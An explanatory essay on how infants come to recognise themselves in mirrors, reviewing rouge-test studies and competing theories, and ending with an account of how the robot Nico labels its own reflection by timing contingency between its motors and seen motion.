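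Leed, Chinn and Lockman (2019), in *Reaching to the Self*, placed small vibrating targets on the heads and arms of 78 infants between 7 and 21 months old. The older infants were better at reaching the targets. Infants who located a target with their eyes were also more likely to reach it, but infants can't see a spot on their own face without a mirror.

*Development of Infant Reaching Strategies to Tactile Targets on the Face* describes how younger infants respond to something on their face. Researchers followed the same infants over their first year, placing one vibrating target at a time on the face. Early on, an infant might rub the target against the chair to remove it. As the infants got older, they used their hands more. Later, they used the palm or fingers more often instead of the back of the hand, and more of them grasped the target. Infants can also reach the area around the mouth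 before they can reach the ears or temples, so whether a five-month-old could touch a spot of rouge may depend on where it is.

The rouge test is harder than this because the spot can't be felt. Hoffmann and colleagues doubted that toddlers work out the mark's position from the geometry of the mirror. They thought a child more likely locates it by nearby features, such as the nose, and then reaches as if touched there. A child might also guide their hand by watching it in the mirror, or reach roughly and feel around. Researchers could tell these strategies apart by recording where children look, how direct the reach is and whether they need a second attempt.

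The side of the face that a child touches would also be informative. A spot on a child's right cheek appears on the right of the mirror, where another child facing them would have a left cheek. A child who took the image for another child, and checked the same cheek as the other child's, would therefore touch the wrong side. A child who copied the image side for side would touch the correct cheek by accident. Asendorpf and colleagues accepted a touch to either cheek, so their pass rate doesn't reflect this difference, and a mark on the nose, like Edison's, can't reveal it.

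### Training with vibrating discs

If children reach for the mark much as they reach for a touch, practice at finding touches should help them pass the mirror test. UT Austin's *Self Recognition and Tactile Guidance*, a summary of work from Lockman's laboratory, reports that gentle touches at known places on the body speed up infants' ability to locate a touch, and that infants who are better at this are more likely to pass. That correlation could arise just because some infants develop faster at everything, so an experiment was needed to show that one ability helps the other.

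UT Austin's *First Recognition of Self in the Mirror Is Spurred by Touch* describes a study that Lisa Chinn, Claire Noonan, Katarina Patton and Jeffrey Lockman published in 2024. They started with children of about 14 months, younger than most who pass the mirror test. They put small vibrating discs on the children's foreheads and cheeks, and the children reached up and touched them. Then they turned the children to face a mirror and watched them reach for the discs again. Next, they gave the children the ordinary test with a mark of paint or make-up. Other children had the same sessions with the mirror but no discs. The two groups were comparable at the start, and the researchers saw the children every month until they recognised themselves or reached 21 months.

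Children who had practised with the discs recognised themselves about two months earlier, on average, than is typical. Monthly testing may itself have improved their performance, so the control children are a better comparison than the typical age. According to the abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Touch and See*, the trained infants succeeded earlier than both a group matched to them by age and a group followed over the same months without the discs. Children could also pass by saying their name or "me", which is a looser rule than requiring them to touch the mark, but practice at finding discs is unlikely to have taught them to say "me".

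The experiment gives good evidence that practice touching their own faces helps children pass the mark test earlier, but it is less clear which step the practice helped with. It might have improved the children's map of their own face, so that they could reach a place they had already recognised in the mirror. Or it might have helped them recognise the image in the first place. A child who feels a buzz on their forehead, sees a disc there in the mirror and watches a hand reach it just as their own fingers do gets unusually good evidence about whose face it is. The discs may also have taught the children simply to touch things on their faces in that room.

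Lockman told the university that "exploring the body is the gateway to self-knowledge", which fits the second possibility best. *Self-recognition* (2024), a commentary in the same journal, also emphasises that the infants touched the target while looking at themselves. But the trained children practised both with and without the mirror. Separating the explanations would require a group that touched the discs only while facing away from the mirror. If that group passed just as early, the benefit would come from practice at reaching.

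Monkeys do not normally pass the mark test. Hoffmann and colleagues describe experiments in which Chang and others used a high-power laser to produce a spot that macaques could feel on their skin as well as see in the mirror. Monkeys that had learned to connect the feeling with the sight did better on later mirror tests. This raises the same question about what the training supplied, and it is more contentious with monkeys because critics suspect that training teaches them to touch the mark without recognizing themselves.

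### From a first touch to a reliable one

Edison's work suggests that children don't pass the mark test consistently when they first begin to pass it. Edison tested 90 children once each, ten at every month of age from 15 to 23 months, and the proportion who touched the mark rose sharply between 16 and 17 months. Edison also visited ten other children at home every two weeks over the same age range. They first touched the mark at 17.1 months on average, but didn't touch it on three consecutive visits until 19.1 months.

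One boy touched his nose at 15.5 months. From 16.5 to 18.5 months he stared at his reflection or seemed embarrassed, and he didn't pass three times in a row until he was 19 months old. *Variability in the early development of visual self-recognition* (Courage, Edison and Howe, 2004) describes a study of the same design, with ten toddlers seen every two weeks. Mirror self-recognition appeared gradually in individual children and varied widely before it settled, but results from children tested only once gave the impression of an abrupt change.

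If the boy's first touch wasn't an accident, he could complete every step at 15.5 months but then didn't do so again for weeks. He is unlikely to have forgotten how to reach his nose, but his attention or his interest in the spot could easily have varied from one visit to the next. It's also possible that recognising himself was a new ability that worked on some days and not others, which is closer to Edison's view.

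Edison concluded that repeated testing had made the ten children pass sooner. The comparison rather favored that conclusion, because it set the average age of their first pass against the age by which three quarters of the other children had passed. A child who takes a test more than a dozen times also has more chances to pass it once. The ten did pass more often than the others at the same ages, so practice may well have helped, but they were also tested at home instead of in a laboratory, which could have contributed to the difference.

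### Caring about the spot

Many children stare quietly at the mirror, as the boy did. At 18 months, six of the ten children in Edison's study touched the mark, and nine would have passed if staring had counted as recognition. Edison came to believe that many of the children who stared knew who they were looking at. Some seemed surprised by the spot and then carried on as though it didn't bother them. Edison had watched the same children for months, so this impression deserves some weight, but we would also expect a child who was puzzled by the image to stare.

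The doll experiment by Asendorpf and colleagues is a better guide, because it gave children a reason to clean the spot and then counted only those who did. Edison takes its higher pass rate to mean that the typical age for passing is about 17 months rather than 18, so willingness would account for about a month. DiBiase and Lewis's finding that fussy, irritable and fearful infants were more likely to pass points the same way but is harder to interpret. These infants may recognise themselves sooner, or they may just object more readily to a dirty nose.

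*Social awareness and early self-recognition* (2012) reports an experiment with 86 children between 14 and 52 months old that suggests a limit to how much willingness to touch the mark matters. Some children took the ordinary test. For others, the experimenter and the parent also wore the mark, so that a marked face looked normal. About as many children passed in each condition, but those surrounded by marked adults hesitated more and often touched the mark without removing it, seemingly because they wondered whether they were supposed to have it.

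Children in some other parts of the world are much less likely to touch the mark. Studies in rural India, Cameroon, Fiji and Peru have found delays, sometimes of years (Jarrett, 2016). In *Cultural Variations in Children's Mirror Self-Recognition*, Broesch, Callaghan and colleagues (2011) gave a simplified mark test to 82 Kenyan children between 18 months and six years old, and very few reacted spontaneously to the mark. Yet most six-year-olds in Kenya surely know what they look like. Broesch and colleagues suggested that these children had learned to comply with adults more than to act on their own initiative, and so may have left the mark alone because they assumed someone had put it there on purpose. According to *The Psychologist*, they also considered that the children were less used to mirrors.

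More recent results from Vanuatu, in the South Pacific, are less extreme. In *Mirror Self-Recognition in ni-Vanuatu Toddlers*, Petrović, Schäfer and colleagues tested 56 children aged 17 to 36 months in a rural subsistence-farming community. Overall 29% passed, the youngest at 24 months. Most children passed by the end of their third year, roughly a year later than in Western samples. A simple habit of leaving marks alone wouldn't produce such a clear improvement with age.

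The children also took a control test with a mark on the leg, and those who did well on one test tended to do well on the other. This is some evidence that willingness matters, because a child who ignores marks wherever they are would fail both. However, age could produce the same pattern if older children did better on both. The children who touched the mark on their face were also more likely to groom themselves or look embarrassed at the mirror. This supports the view that the children who passed had recognised themselves, but it can't show that those who failed had not.

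The cultural results make it risky to conclude that children who don't touch the mark lack the ability the test is meant to detect. A similar cultural explanation doesn't account for the delay in Western children, because most of them touch the mark by age two, and what they are taught about touching such marks presumably doesn't reverse between 14 and 20 months.

### How much of the year this could explain

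Suppose infants recognise themselves in the mirror at five months and fail the rouge test only because of the other steps. They are still learning to reach unseen places on the face throughout their first year, which could hide their recognition for a while. A rouge test can't show whether a five-month-old who can't get a hand to their cheek knows whose cheek it is. So several months of the gap, perhaps as many as six, are very weak evidence for or against recognition.

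This explanation works less well for the months after the first birthday. By about 14 months, children can reach for a buzzing disc on their forehead or cheek, and their own face has long been familiar to them. Yet in the three early studies that Edison reviews, no child under 15 months touched the mark. Training with discs brought success forward by about two months, and the doll made a difference of about one month. The two effects shouldn't simply be added together, because a child who has spent several sessions touching discs may also have learned that adults want them to touch their face.

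Training that began earlier might save more than two months. But even children who had practised reaching for their own faces at 14 months didn't usually pass until some time afterwards, so unless the training was slow to take effect, they still lacked something else. Southgate reports that children who pass at 18 months better remember objects assigned to themselves, while those who fail better remember objects assigned to someone else. Clumsy reaching or indifference to a spot would not predict this difference.

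## What changes between five and eighteen months

Children who pass the mirror test at 18 months might have acquired an idea of themselves that the others lack, or they might have become better at something more ordinary, such as comparing what they see with what they expected to see. In *A longitudinal study of the emerging self*, Kristen-Antonow, Sodian and colleagues (2015) sort psychologists' explanations into lean, rich and intermediate ones.

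A lean reading explains a child's success by the simplest process that could have produced it, and a rich one explains it by self-awareness or a self-concept. On the lean reading, the five-month-old watching two pairs of legs only has to compare felt movement with seen movement. Even the leanest workable reading of the touch at 18 months has to include more than that comparison, because the child must also connect a place on the image with a place on their own face.

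The lean reading is a sensible default because it is simpler, but only as long as the rich reading predicts nothing extra. If the children who pass also differed from the others in ways unrelated to mirrors, faces or reaching, the lean reading would have to explain those differences too, and might end up no simpler than the rich one.

### Lean readings of the touch

In Mitchell's theory, called kinaesthetic-visual matching, children match the felt position of their body to a picture of it. Kinaesthetic information is the part of proprioception that comes from movement. According to Boyle's account of the theory in *Mirror Self Recognition and Self-Identification*, the child uses the feeling of their own movements to form a mental picture of how their body looks from outside. The picture is only a rough outline with the parts in the right places, but it changes as the child moves. The child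 compares it with the figure in the mirror and finds that the two have the same shape and move together. A child who also knows that mirrors show the things in front of them can conclude that the figure shows their own body. Mitchell accepts that this takes some representation of oneself, but the child only has to use it, not think about it.

Five-month-olds can tell that the legs on a screen kick when they kick, and in which direction. They have not been shown to do anything as demanding as knowing how their head looks from the front when it feels tilted, which is harder because they never see their head directly. Mitchell can use this difference to explain the delay of about a year before mirror self-recognition without invoking a self-concept. The theory is easy to mistake for a claim about contingency detection alone, and Mitchell (2015) complains that a critic who seemed to agree with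 it still misdescribed it in several ways.

Celia Heyes proposed a simpler explanation in 1994. As Boyle reports her view, an animal can pass the mark test by using the mirror as displaced visual feedback, which means watching the results of its own movements in a place where they don't normally appear. People do this when they steer a cursor on a screen. In *Self-recognition in primates: irreverence, irrelevance and irony*, Heyes (1996) doubts both that the mark test is a valid measure of mirror self-recognition and that a self-concept would explain the ability.

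Some of Heyes's doubts were specific to chimpanzees and don't apply to toddlers, who have had no anaesthetic. If Gallup's animals were still drowsy from the anaesthetic when observers counted their face touches without the mirror, they might have touched their faces more later even without a mirror. Gallup's side replied that nobody would knowingly test a sedated animal, and pointed to the chimpanzees without mirror experience as a control, which Heyes thought inadequate. Povinelli, Gallup and colleagues returned to the dispute in *Chimpanzees recognize themselves in mirrors* (1997).

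Her idea about feedback has a different problem, because monkeys can do cursor tasks too, as Boyle points out. Japanese macaques have even learned to guide a hand they could see only in a mirror, for instance to pick out a box with food in it. The same macaques kept failing self-recognition tests, so passing must require more than skill with displaced feedback.

Suddendorf and Butler (2013), in *The nature of visual self-recognition*, favour a more general ability called secondary representation. An infant's primary representation is a model of how things are now. In the second year, children also begin to hold models of how things were, might be or are only pretended to be, and to compare these with the present. At the mirror, a child compares the face they see with the face they expected to see. Suddendorf describes this in Nautilus' *When does a consciousness test not test for consciousness*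 as the ability to "mentally entertain and relate multiple models of the world". A child who pretends that a banana is a telephone also holds two models of one thing, and doesn't need special insight into themselves to do so.

An experiment by Nielsen, Suddendorf and Slaughter is the best evidence that expected appearance matters. They tested whether children could find a mark on their legs instead of their face, after secretly changing the children's trousers. The children did much worse. Other two-year-olds who saw the new trousers for about 30 seconds before the test did well. The legs moved with the child in both cases, so matching by movement should have worked equally well. Kristen-Antonow and colleagues conclude that results like this rule out the leanest interpretations of mirror self-recognition.

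That seems right for an account in which the child uses only movement. The trousers are less of a problem for Mitchell, whose account doesn't require children to find the mark by movement. A child might use movement to work out whose legs they are, then fail to notice a small mark because the trousers are so surprising. The experiment shows that children use an expectation about their looks at some point, but not that this is how they decide the image is of them.

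### "That's me"

Boyle thinks Mitchell's account and Suddendorf and Butler's leave out the same step. Monkeys can see much of their own bodies, and they can use a mirror to find food. They should be able to compare the animal in the mirror with what they know of their own appearance and conclude that they are seeing themselves. Since they don't, something about that conclusion itself must be difficult.

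The difficulty, in Boyle's view, is the thought "that's me". Someone who feels their arm move doesn't have to work out whose arm it is, because the feeling could only be about their own. Philosophers say that such a judgement is immune to error through misidentification. A judgement based on a picture is open to this error. For example, I might see an angry face in a live video of a crowd and mistake it for my own.

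Boyle's example is Winnie-the-Pooh, who follows a trail of footprints round a thicket, believing that a creature called a woozle left them. Christopher Robin points out that Pooh has been walking in circles. Pooh had seen the footprints and knew that he was walking, but he lacked the thought that he and the woozle were the same. Boyle calls the ability to have such thoughts objective self-awareness, because it involves thinking of oneself as one object among others. It doesn't require knowledge of one's own mind.

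A five-month-old who detects that the legs on the screen move in time with the kicks they feel may still not realize that the legs are their own. Infants can feel only their own kicks, but the screen could be showing anyone's legs. Winnie-the-Pooh was in a similar position when he followed his own footprints without realizing they were his.

The argument assumes that monkeys fail because they can't have the thought, but they might fail for more ordinary reasons. The macaques that Chang and others trained with a laser began to touch marks, and it would be surprising if pairing a spot with an irritating feeling had given them a new kind of thought. Boyle notes that Gallup and Anderson regard those animals as only simulating self-recognition. They may be right, but critics who discount every monkey that passes can't then use the lack of passes as evidence.

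### Rich readings of the touch

Gallup reads much more into the touch than Boyle does. He takes it as evidence of a self-concept that includes a sense of identity, of being the same person over time, and of being the one who acts. He also thinks a creature with this self-concept can use its knowledge of how it feels to be hungry or frightened to infer what others feel.

Boyle objects that nothing in a mirror task draws attention to the mind. A child has to compare what they feel with what they see, but doesn't have to think about their senses, let alone their past. This is persuasive about what the task requires, but it leaves open whether the richer concept appears at about the same time, which would make the touch a useful sign of it.

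Gallup, Platek and Spaulding (2014), in *The nature of visual self-recognition revisited*, answered Suddendorf and Butler within a year. Both sides agree that children who touch the mark recognise themselves, but they disagree about how much else this shows. If, as Gallup's theory holds, we understand other minds by knowing our own, children who pass should also be better at understanding other people. But Suddendorf and Butler can predict much the same thing, because thinking about what someone else sees also requires holding two models at once. Evidence that passing goes with empathy or perspective-taking therefore supports both sides against Heyes but does little to decide between them.

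Rochat (2003), in *Five levels of self-awareness as they unfold early in life*, describes five levels instead of choosing a single moment at which the self appears. He also includes a level 0, at which an animal takes the reflection for part of its surroundings, like a canary singing to a mirror in its cage.

| Level | What the child does | Approximate age |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Differentiation | Registers that felt and seen movement match perfectly | From birth |
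| 2. Situation | Explores how their own body relates to things around it | From 2 months |
| 3. Identification | Touches the mark on their own face | From 18 months |
| 4. Permanence | Recognises themselves in past pictures and films | From about 3 years |
| 5. Self-consciousness | Thinks about how they appear to other people | From 4 to 5 years |

Some of the evidence for the early levels is direct. Newborns turn their heads towards a touch on the cheek, and Rochat and Hespos found that day-old infants did this more when an experimenter touched them than when their own hand did. In another experiment, infants sucked on a pacifier that produced sounds. Two-month-olds sucked differently when the pitch followed the pressure of their mouth than when it varied at random, but newborns did not.

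Both results also have simpler explanations. An infant whose nervous system damps its response to touches it has caused would turn less towards its own hand, even with no sense of its body as its own. Rochat's levels describe what children do at each age better than they explain how children get from one level to the next. Southgate makes this criticism, noting that Rochat proposes no specific mechanism that would add each level. Infants detect contingency at level 1 before they touch the mark at level 3, but that order doesn't show that the first ability develops into the second, since learning to walk also comes before touching the mark and isn't thought to develop into self-recognition.

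### Southgate's account of where the concept comes from

Southgate's own proposal starts instead with the heartbeat. Matching felt and seen movement can guide an infant's actions, but no amount of matching produces a self-concept by itself. Southgate argues that infants need a reason to look for something the concept could be about, and that other people's gaze gives them that reason.

When someone looks an infant in the eye, the infant's heart rate changes. People rarely notice a steady heartbeat because it is so predictable, but they can become aware of an unexpected change. The brain also responds to each heartbeat, and in adults this response is stronger when they think about themselves or hear their own name. Southgate suggests that the response marks the change in heart rate as belonging to one's own body. After many such moments, the infant comes to associate being looked at with this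 bodily feeling.

By the end of the first year, infants also firmly expect a gaze to be directed at something. If an adult looks behind a screen, they expect something to be there. When an adult looks straight at them, they expect the adult to be looking at something too, but don't yet know what. Southgate thinks the infant's mind reserves a place for this missing target and fills it with the feeling that eye contact brings, which produces a bare concept of oneself as a thing that others can see. The infant adds a name, preferences and a past to this concept later.

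This is a much thinner self-concept than Gallup's and closer to what Boyle's "that's me" requires. It also makes sense of the order in which the two abilities appear, since infants detect contingency long before they understand that gaze has a target.

The evidence for the separate steps is better than the evidence that they combine in this way. Infants can tell a shape that bounces in time with their heartbeat from one that does not, and at six months, those who had more eye contact with their caregiver did so more accurately. In one study that Southgate cites, eye contact at three months predicted mirror self-recognition at 18 to 20 months. Kristen-Antonow and colleagues describe research in which children in Greece, where parents spend a lot of time face to face with infants, recognised themselves earlier than children in Cameroon, where parents rely more on holding and touch. Children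 in Costa Rica came in between. But these places differ in many other ways, and a reluctance to touch the mark, which Broesch and colleagues suspected in Kenya, could produce the same ranking.

Blind infants would be a harder test, because they get no eye contact yet surely come to think about themselves. Southgate acknowledges that affectionate touch and speech directed at an infant also change the infant's heart rate, and that such speech, at least, leads infants to expect it to be about something. Blind children could presumably build the concept from touch and speech, perhaps more slowly.

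A child who has a self-concept still has to work out that the face in the mirror is their own. The obvious way is to notice that it moves when they do. So even if Southgate is right that contingency detection doesn't produce the self-concept, it could still be what lets a child apply the concept to a reflection.

### Does early detection predict later recognition?

If contingency detection at five months gradually turns into mirror self-recognition, infants who are ahead in one should tend to be ahead in the other. Klein-Radukic and Zmyj (2020) tested this in *No evidence for infants’ contingency detection as a precursor of toddlers’ self-recognition* by following 113 children for almost two years.

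Klein-Radukic and Zmyj gave infants two tasks at six and nine months in which they could look at a live view of themselves or at a noncontingent one. One score measured the infant's preference for the noncontingent view. The other counted a strong preference for either view, because the researchers reasoned that an infant who looks much longer at one must be able to tell them apart. At 18 months, the children took one mirror test with a mark on the face and another with a mark on the leg. At 26 months, they took a test with their face on video and another leg test. Neither early score predicted how the children did on the later tests.

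Klein-Radukic and Zmyj see this as support for the view, which they credit to Bischof-Köhler, that self-recognition emerges independently of experience with contingencies. That is a stronger conclusion than the result allows, mainly because an infant's looking preference can change so much from one visit to the next, as Zmyj's later study found. Noise of this kind makes a real relation look weaker than it is:

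observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first measure × reliability of second measure)

Reliability here is how closely repeated measurements agree, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for perfect agreement. Suppose the true correlation between detecting contingency and passing the mirror test is 0.5, which would be large for infant research. If the looking score has a reliability of 0.2 and the mirror test 0.7, researchers can expect to see a correlation of only about 0.19. With 113 children, they would miss a correlation of that size about half the time. These reliabilities are guesses, but 0.2 wouldn't be surprising for a score based on a few minutes of an infant's looking.

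The second score doesn't solve the problem, because an infant who noticed the difference can still produce an even split. If nearly all six-month-olds can detect the match, the differences between their scores mostly reflect how bored or curious they were. An ability that every child has can't predict which children will pass first, even if none of them could pass without it. Similarly, children need to hear speech to learn to talk in the usual way, but small differences in hearing among healthy infants predict little about who will talk first.

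The study does count against the idea that a strong preference for the noncontingent view is an early stage of self-recognition, so that infants who show it at six months are much more likely to pass the mirror test at 18 months. About half of children pass at that age, which leaves plenty of variation to predict, so a large effect should have shown up in at least some of the comparisons.

Asendorpf and colleagues avoided some of these problems by testing contingency detection and the rouge test at the same age, and by measuring what children did instead of where they looked. An adult copied everything the child did for up to five minutes. Many of the 18-month-olds noticed and tested the adult by quickly changing what they were doing with a toy while watching closely to see whether the adult would follow. Of the children who recognised themselves, 57% tested the adult at least once, compared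 with 56% of those who did not. The recognisers varied their actions more while testing, at about ten different actions a minute against eight, but that was the only clear difference.

Many children who can't yet pass the mirror test know when something depends on their own movements, and will experiment with it. An adult who copies a child is less exact than a mirror, but the children who failed the test didn't fail because they lacked interest in contingency.

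### Social responses at nine months

Southgate's theory predicts that the important early abilities will be social. Kristen-Antonow and colleagues followed 89 children in Munich from nine months to four years, though they had usable results from fewer at each stage. At nine months, an experimenter chatted and played with each infant, then suddenly stopped responding and held a blank expression. Infants in this situation typically smile and look less at the adult, and fidget or babble to restart the interaction. At 24 months, the children took the rouge test, and 68% passed.

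Infants who had looked less at the adult when the adult stopped responding were more likely to pass the mirror test 15 months later. The correlation was 0.29 among 50 children. Smiling less didn't predict passing, nor did trying to restart the game. A task at 12 months, which measured whether infants preferred an adult who copied them to one who did something else, didn't predict it either.

One significant result among four could easily be luck, and this one only just reached the usual threshold. After the researchers adjusted for the other measures and the child's sex, the odds of passing were about ten times higher for infants who had looked away. However, their figures imply a margin of error from about 1.2 times to nearly 80 times, so the estimate of ten is too imprecise to rely on. The full set of measures correctly classified 76.5% of the children, only a modest improvement on the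 roughly 68% achieved by guessing that every child would pass.

Even if the result were secure, it could be explained in more than one way. Infants who look away when an adult freezes may be especially sensitive to the break in contingency, which is of the loose, social kind that Watson described. They may also just have lost interest sooner. The measures that look most like wanting to be seen by someone did not predict passing, contrary to what Southgate's theory would lead us to expect. The study didn't measure how well the same infants detected a perfect match, so it can't show that social sensitivity predicts recognition any better than bodily sensitivity does.

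A more recent study, *Who Am I?* (2024), asked parents of 74 children aged 14 to 36 months about their child's development, then asked again three months later. Children whose self-reflection grew over that time also progressed in pretend play, helping others, imitation and pointing things out. The study found no strong predictor of self-reflection itself. Three months is a short time, and parents who notice one new skill may notice others, but the result gives little reason to look for a single early ability that develops into the self.

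### Just before children pass

Perhaps the link between contingency and recognition only appears when a child is about to pass the mirror test. Filippetti and Tsakiris looked for it at that stage in *Just Before I Recognize Myself* (2018). They showed 26 children aged 18 months a photograph of their own face beside one of another child. On the screen, a hand stroked the cheek of each face while an experimenter stroked the child's cheek with a brush, either at the same time or three seconds out of step. The children then took the mirror test, and 15 passed.

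The researchers expected the 11 children who failed the mirror test to look longer at their own face, especially when the strokes they felt and saw coincided. Ten of the 11 did look longer at themselves, while those who passed showed no significant preference, but the timing of the strokes made no difference to either group. Filippetti and Tsakiris suggest that children on the verge of recognising themselves are learning their own features, and that contingency matters less at this age than it did before.

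There are reasons to be careful with this result. The researchers excluded 23 other children who were more interested in the brush than in the screen, and those children were paying the most attention to the touch. A stroke from someone else also carries no information about the child's own movements, which are what a mirror image matches. And Filippetti and Tsakiris report that an earlier study by Nielsen and others found the opposite preference, with children starting to look longer at their own image when they began to pass. If children are still learning their own face, that could explain the new result, but the explanation would have to change to fit the earlier one.

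Sex may also matter more than these studies were large enough to show. Twelve of the 15 children who passed were girls, compared with four of the 11 who failed. In Munich, 85% of girls and 51% of boys passed at 24 months, and Asendorpf and colleagues found a similar gap at 18 months. Unless researchers control for sex, as Kristen-Antonow and colleagues did, anything else that differs between girls and boys at this age could seem related to self-recognition.

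### What else changes in children who pass

The rich reading is strongest when it explains differences that seem unrelated to mirrors. Southgate notes that children who pass the mirror test are more likely to use personal pronouns, show embarrassment and respond with empathy when someone is upset. Other researchers have found that they do more pretend play.

All these abilities develop quickly in the second year, so a study of children of different ages will almost certainly find some association between them. Even among children of the same age, those who are ahead in language tend to be ahead in other things. The association with empathy remains when researchers control for age, which makes it more credible, but age is only a rough measure of maturity.

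Embarrassment seems more telling. Rochat thinks that children at the mirror discover a gap between how they feel from inside and how they look to others. He compares them with adults of the Biami people of Papua New Guinea, who reportedly had no experience of mirrors. When an anthropologist showed them their reflections, they covered their mouths, ducked their heads and then stood staring. Those adults had been able to think about themselves for years, and only the sight of themselves from outside was new. So although embarrassment at a mirror is good evidence that someone recognizes their own face, it is weak evidence of when they first had an idea of themselves.

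Pretend play is some evidence for Suddendorf and Butler's view, since it requires two models of a thing but no model of oneself. So is a result from Asendorpf and colleagues. An adult did something with a toy, such as walking a doll along the floor, and offered the child an identical toy. Most children copied the adult at least briefly, whether or not they had recognised themselves in the mirror. But 17 of the 51 recognisers kept it up for more than ten seconds while regularly looking at the adult, and only one of the 27 others did. In an earlier study, the researchers paired toddlers who didn't know each other. Ten of 12 pairs of recognisers imitated each other for that long, compared with one of nine pairs of non-recognisers.

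Asendorpf and colleagues argue that joining in a game like this requires some understanding of what the other person is trying to do, and that this and self-recognition both depend on secondary representation. They admit that sociability could explain the results instead, since sociable toddlers may enjoy both faces, including the one in the mirror, and playing with strangers. Neither explanation requires a self-concept that has an effect of its own.

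Grosse Wiesmann, Southgate and colleagues reported in 2025 that recognisers remember their own objects better, as adults do, while non-recognisers remember other people's objects better. This difference is harder to explain on a lean reading. If the recognisers were merely more mature, they should have remembered everything better. General maturity explains well enough another result, in which children who passed were better at remembering where an object was hidden a year later, but it doesn't explain why the two groups should favour different objects. Southgate adds that the groups performed alike on other measures.

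Mitchell's theory gives no reason to expect this. A child could picture their body from the way it feels without caring which toy is theirs. Suddendorf and Butler could reasonably reply that a child who stores a model of themselves can attach things to it, including toys. But then the child has a lasting representation of themselves that they use even when there is no mirror in sight and nothing to match. Such a representation differs little from Southgate's bare self-concept.

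The memory result is still a correlation. Some children may be more interested in themselves than in other people, which could make them both remember their own toys and inspect their own faces. For this to be a simpler explanation, though, one would have to explain what being interested in oneself means for a child with no concept of self. It might mean being attracted to whatever is nearest or was just handled, if the experiment allowed the objects to differ in these ways.

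Southgate's group also found that when a child's own view of a situation conflicted with someone else's, the 18-month-olds who recognised themselves showed signs of being torn between the two, and the others did not. Southgate's interpretation is that the children who recognised themselves had only just acquired a view of their own that interfered with handling someone else's. This is appealing because it would otherwise be odd for children to become worse at dealing with other people's views as they develop. But a child who had just become able to hold two models at once would show the same conflict, so this finding doesn't distinguish Southgate's account from Suddendorf and Butler's as well as the memory result does.

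### Brain connections and self-recognition

Bulgarelli, Blasi and colleagues (2019), in *Fronto-temporoparietal connectivity and self-awareness in 18-month-olds*, looked for a difference that didn't depend on how children behave in a task. In adults, the default mode network is a group of brain regions active when people rest and let their minds wander, and when they think about themselves. It seems to have more to do with thinking about one's character and feelings than with recognising one's body. If passing the rouge test requires only matching felt movement with seen movement, there is no particular reason for this network to differ between children who pass and those who fail.

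After taking the rouge test, the toddlers sat on a parent's lap and watched coloured bubbles to quiet music, wearing a cap that shone near-infrared light into the head to measure changes in blood oxygen. The researchers calculated how closely the slow rises and falls in one brain region followed those in another, and took this as a measure of how strongly the regions were connected. They had usable recordings from 18 children who passed the test and 22 who did not. The two groups' average ages differed by five days.

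Those who passed had stronger connections between the middle of the frontal lobe and two regions towards the back right of the brain. Both differences remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. However, they appeared only in the signal from oxygenated blood, and not in the signal from deoxygenated blood, which the researchers had also used as a check on the first.

Bulgarelli and colleagues acknowledge that the recognisers may have had more mature brains overall, which could also explain this result. These children also had some stronger connections outside the network, although the difference was clearer inside it. The researchers tested the children only once, so they could not tell whether the connections came before self-recognition, after it or along with it. They also lost data from another 52 toddlers who refused the cap, wriggled too much or gave poor readings,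 and the toddlers who sat still for the bubbles may not be typical.

A bigger difficulty is that adults use the default mode network not only to think about themselves but also to remember the past, plan and work out what other people think. Suddendorf and Butler would expect a child who has just begun to compare models of the world to make more use of regions like these. The result counts against the view that toddlers pass the mirror test by matching movement alone, but it gives no reason to prefer a self-concept to a more general change in how children represent things.

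Southgate took part in all the studies behind the findings on memory, conflicting views and brain connections. That is no reason to disbelieve the findings, but it would be good for other groups to repeat the memory experiment in particular, because much of the case against the leaner interpretations depends on it.

Researchers could use training to go beyond correlation. UT Austin reported that children who practise finding vibrating discs on their faces pass the mirror test earlier. Researchers could give such children the memory task as soon as they pass. If the children had also begun to favour their own objects earlier than usual, it would be hard to argue that practice had only improved their reaching. If they touched the mark but still favoured other people's objects, then a child can pass before the change that Southgate describes, and touching the mark would not alone show that a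 child has a self-concept.

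## How a robot picks out its reflection by contingency alone

The robot Nico can label its own reflection "self" by comparing the times when its motors run with the times when something moves in its camera image. It needs no self-concept, memory of its own appearance or anything like secondary representation. Nico's designers published the calculation step by step, so we can see exactly what its success depends on, which we can't do with infants.

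### Learning a time window

Michel, Gold and Scassellati published an earlier, simpler method in 2004 that relies on the delay between a motor command and the movement the camera picks up. *Learning About the Self and Others Through Contingency* (Gold and Scassellati, 2005) describes how this kind of method worked on Nico.

Left alone, the robot Nico moved its arm at random. Its computer timed the delay between each command to the arm and the appearance of a new patch of motion in the image. The delays averaged about 600 milliseconds, with a spread of almost 400. Nico used the middle 95% of them as its time window, which excluded camera noise that came too early and small wrist movements that showed up too late. The window barely changed after about 20 measurements. From then on, the program labelled a patch of motion "self" if it first appeared inside the window after a command.

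The program can label a reflection "self" with no extra training, because the reflected arm starts to move at the same moment as the real one. It can also mislabel a person who starts moving at the right moment. Gold and Scassellati asked a woman to shake her hand as soon as Nico moved, and the program labelled some part of her hand "self" in 15 of 44 attempts. It judged a movement only by when it began, so it ignored what she did afterwards.

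The program also had no label for any part of the robot that was still, so Gold and Scassellati wrote in 2005 that Nico would fail the mirror test given to chimpanzees and infants.

### Three explanations for a moving patch

The 2007 program keeps a running record for each object instead of judging one movement at a time. Nico's vision software ignores everything that has not moved since the session began, groups the remaining pixels into regions and follows each region from frame to frame. About nine times a second, it records, as yes or no, whether each region is moving and whether the robot's own motors are running. The classification does not use shape, colour, speed or direction.

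The program then compares three explanations of the record. For each one, it calculates a likelihood, which is the probability of seeing that record if the explanation were true.

The "inanimate" explanation treats motion as an accident, such as camera noise or somebody dropping the object. The region has the same small chance r of appearing to move in every frame. If it moved in k frames out of n, then

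likelihood(inanimate) = r^k × (1 − r)^(n − k)

Under the "self" explanation, the chance of seeing motion depends on Nico's motors. It has one value when they are on and another when they are off. Write M for what the camera shows in a frame (motion or no motion) and A for the state of the motors (on or off). The program takes the probability of each M given the A that went with it, and multiplies:

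likelihood(self) = P(M₁ | A₁) × P(M₂ | A₂) × … × P(Mₙ | Aₙ)

A person's movements also have a source that switches on and off, but Nico has no readings from it. The "animate other" explanation is therefore the "self" formula with the motor states hidden. The program has to consider every sequence of on and off states that the person might have gone through, and weight each by how plausible it is:

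likelihood(animate other) = the sum, over all possible sequences of A, of P(sequence) × P(M₁ | A₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Aₙ)

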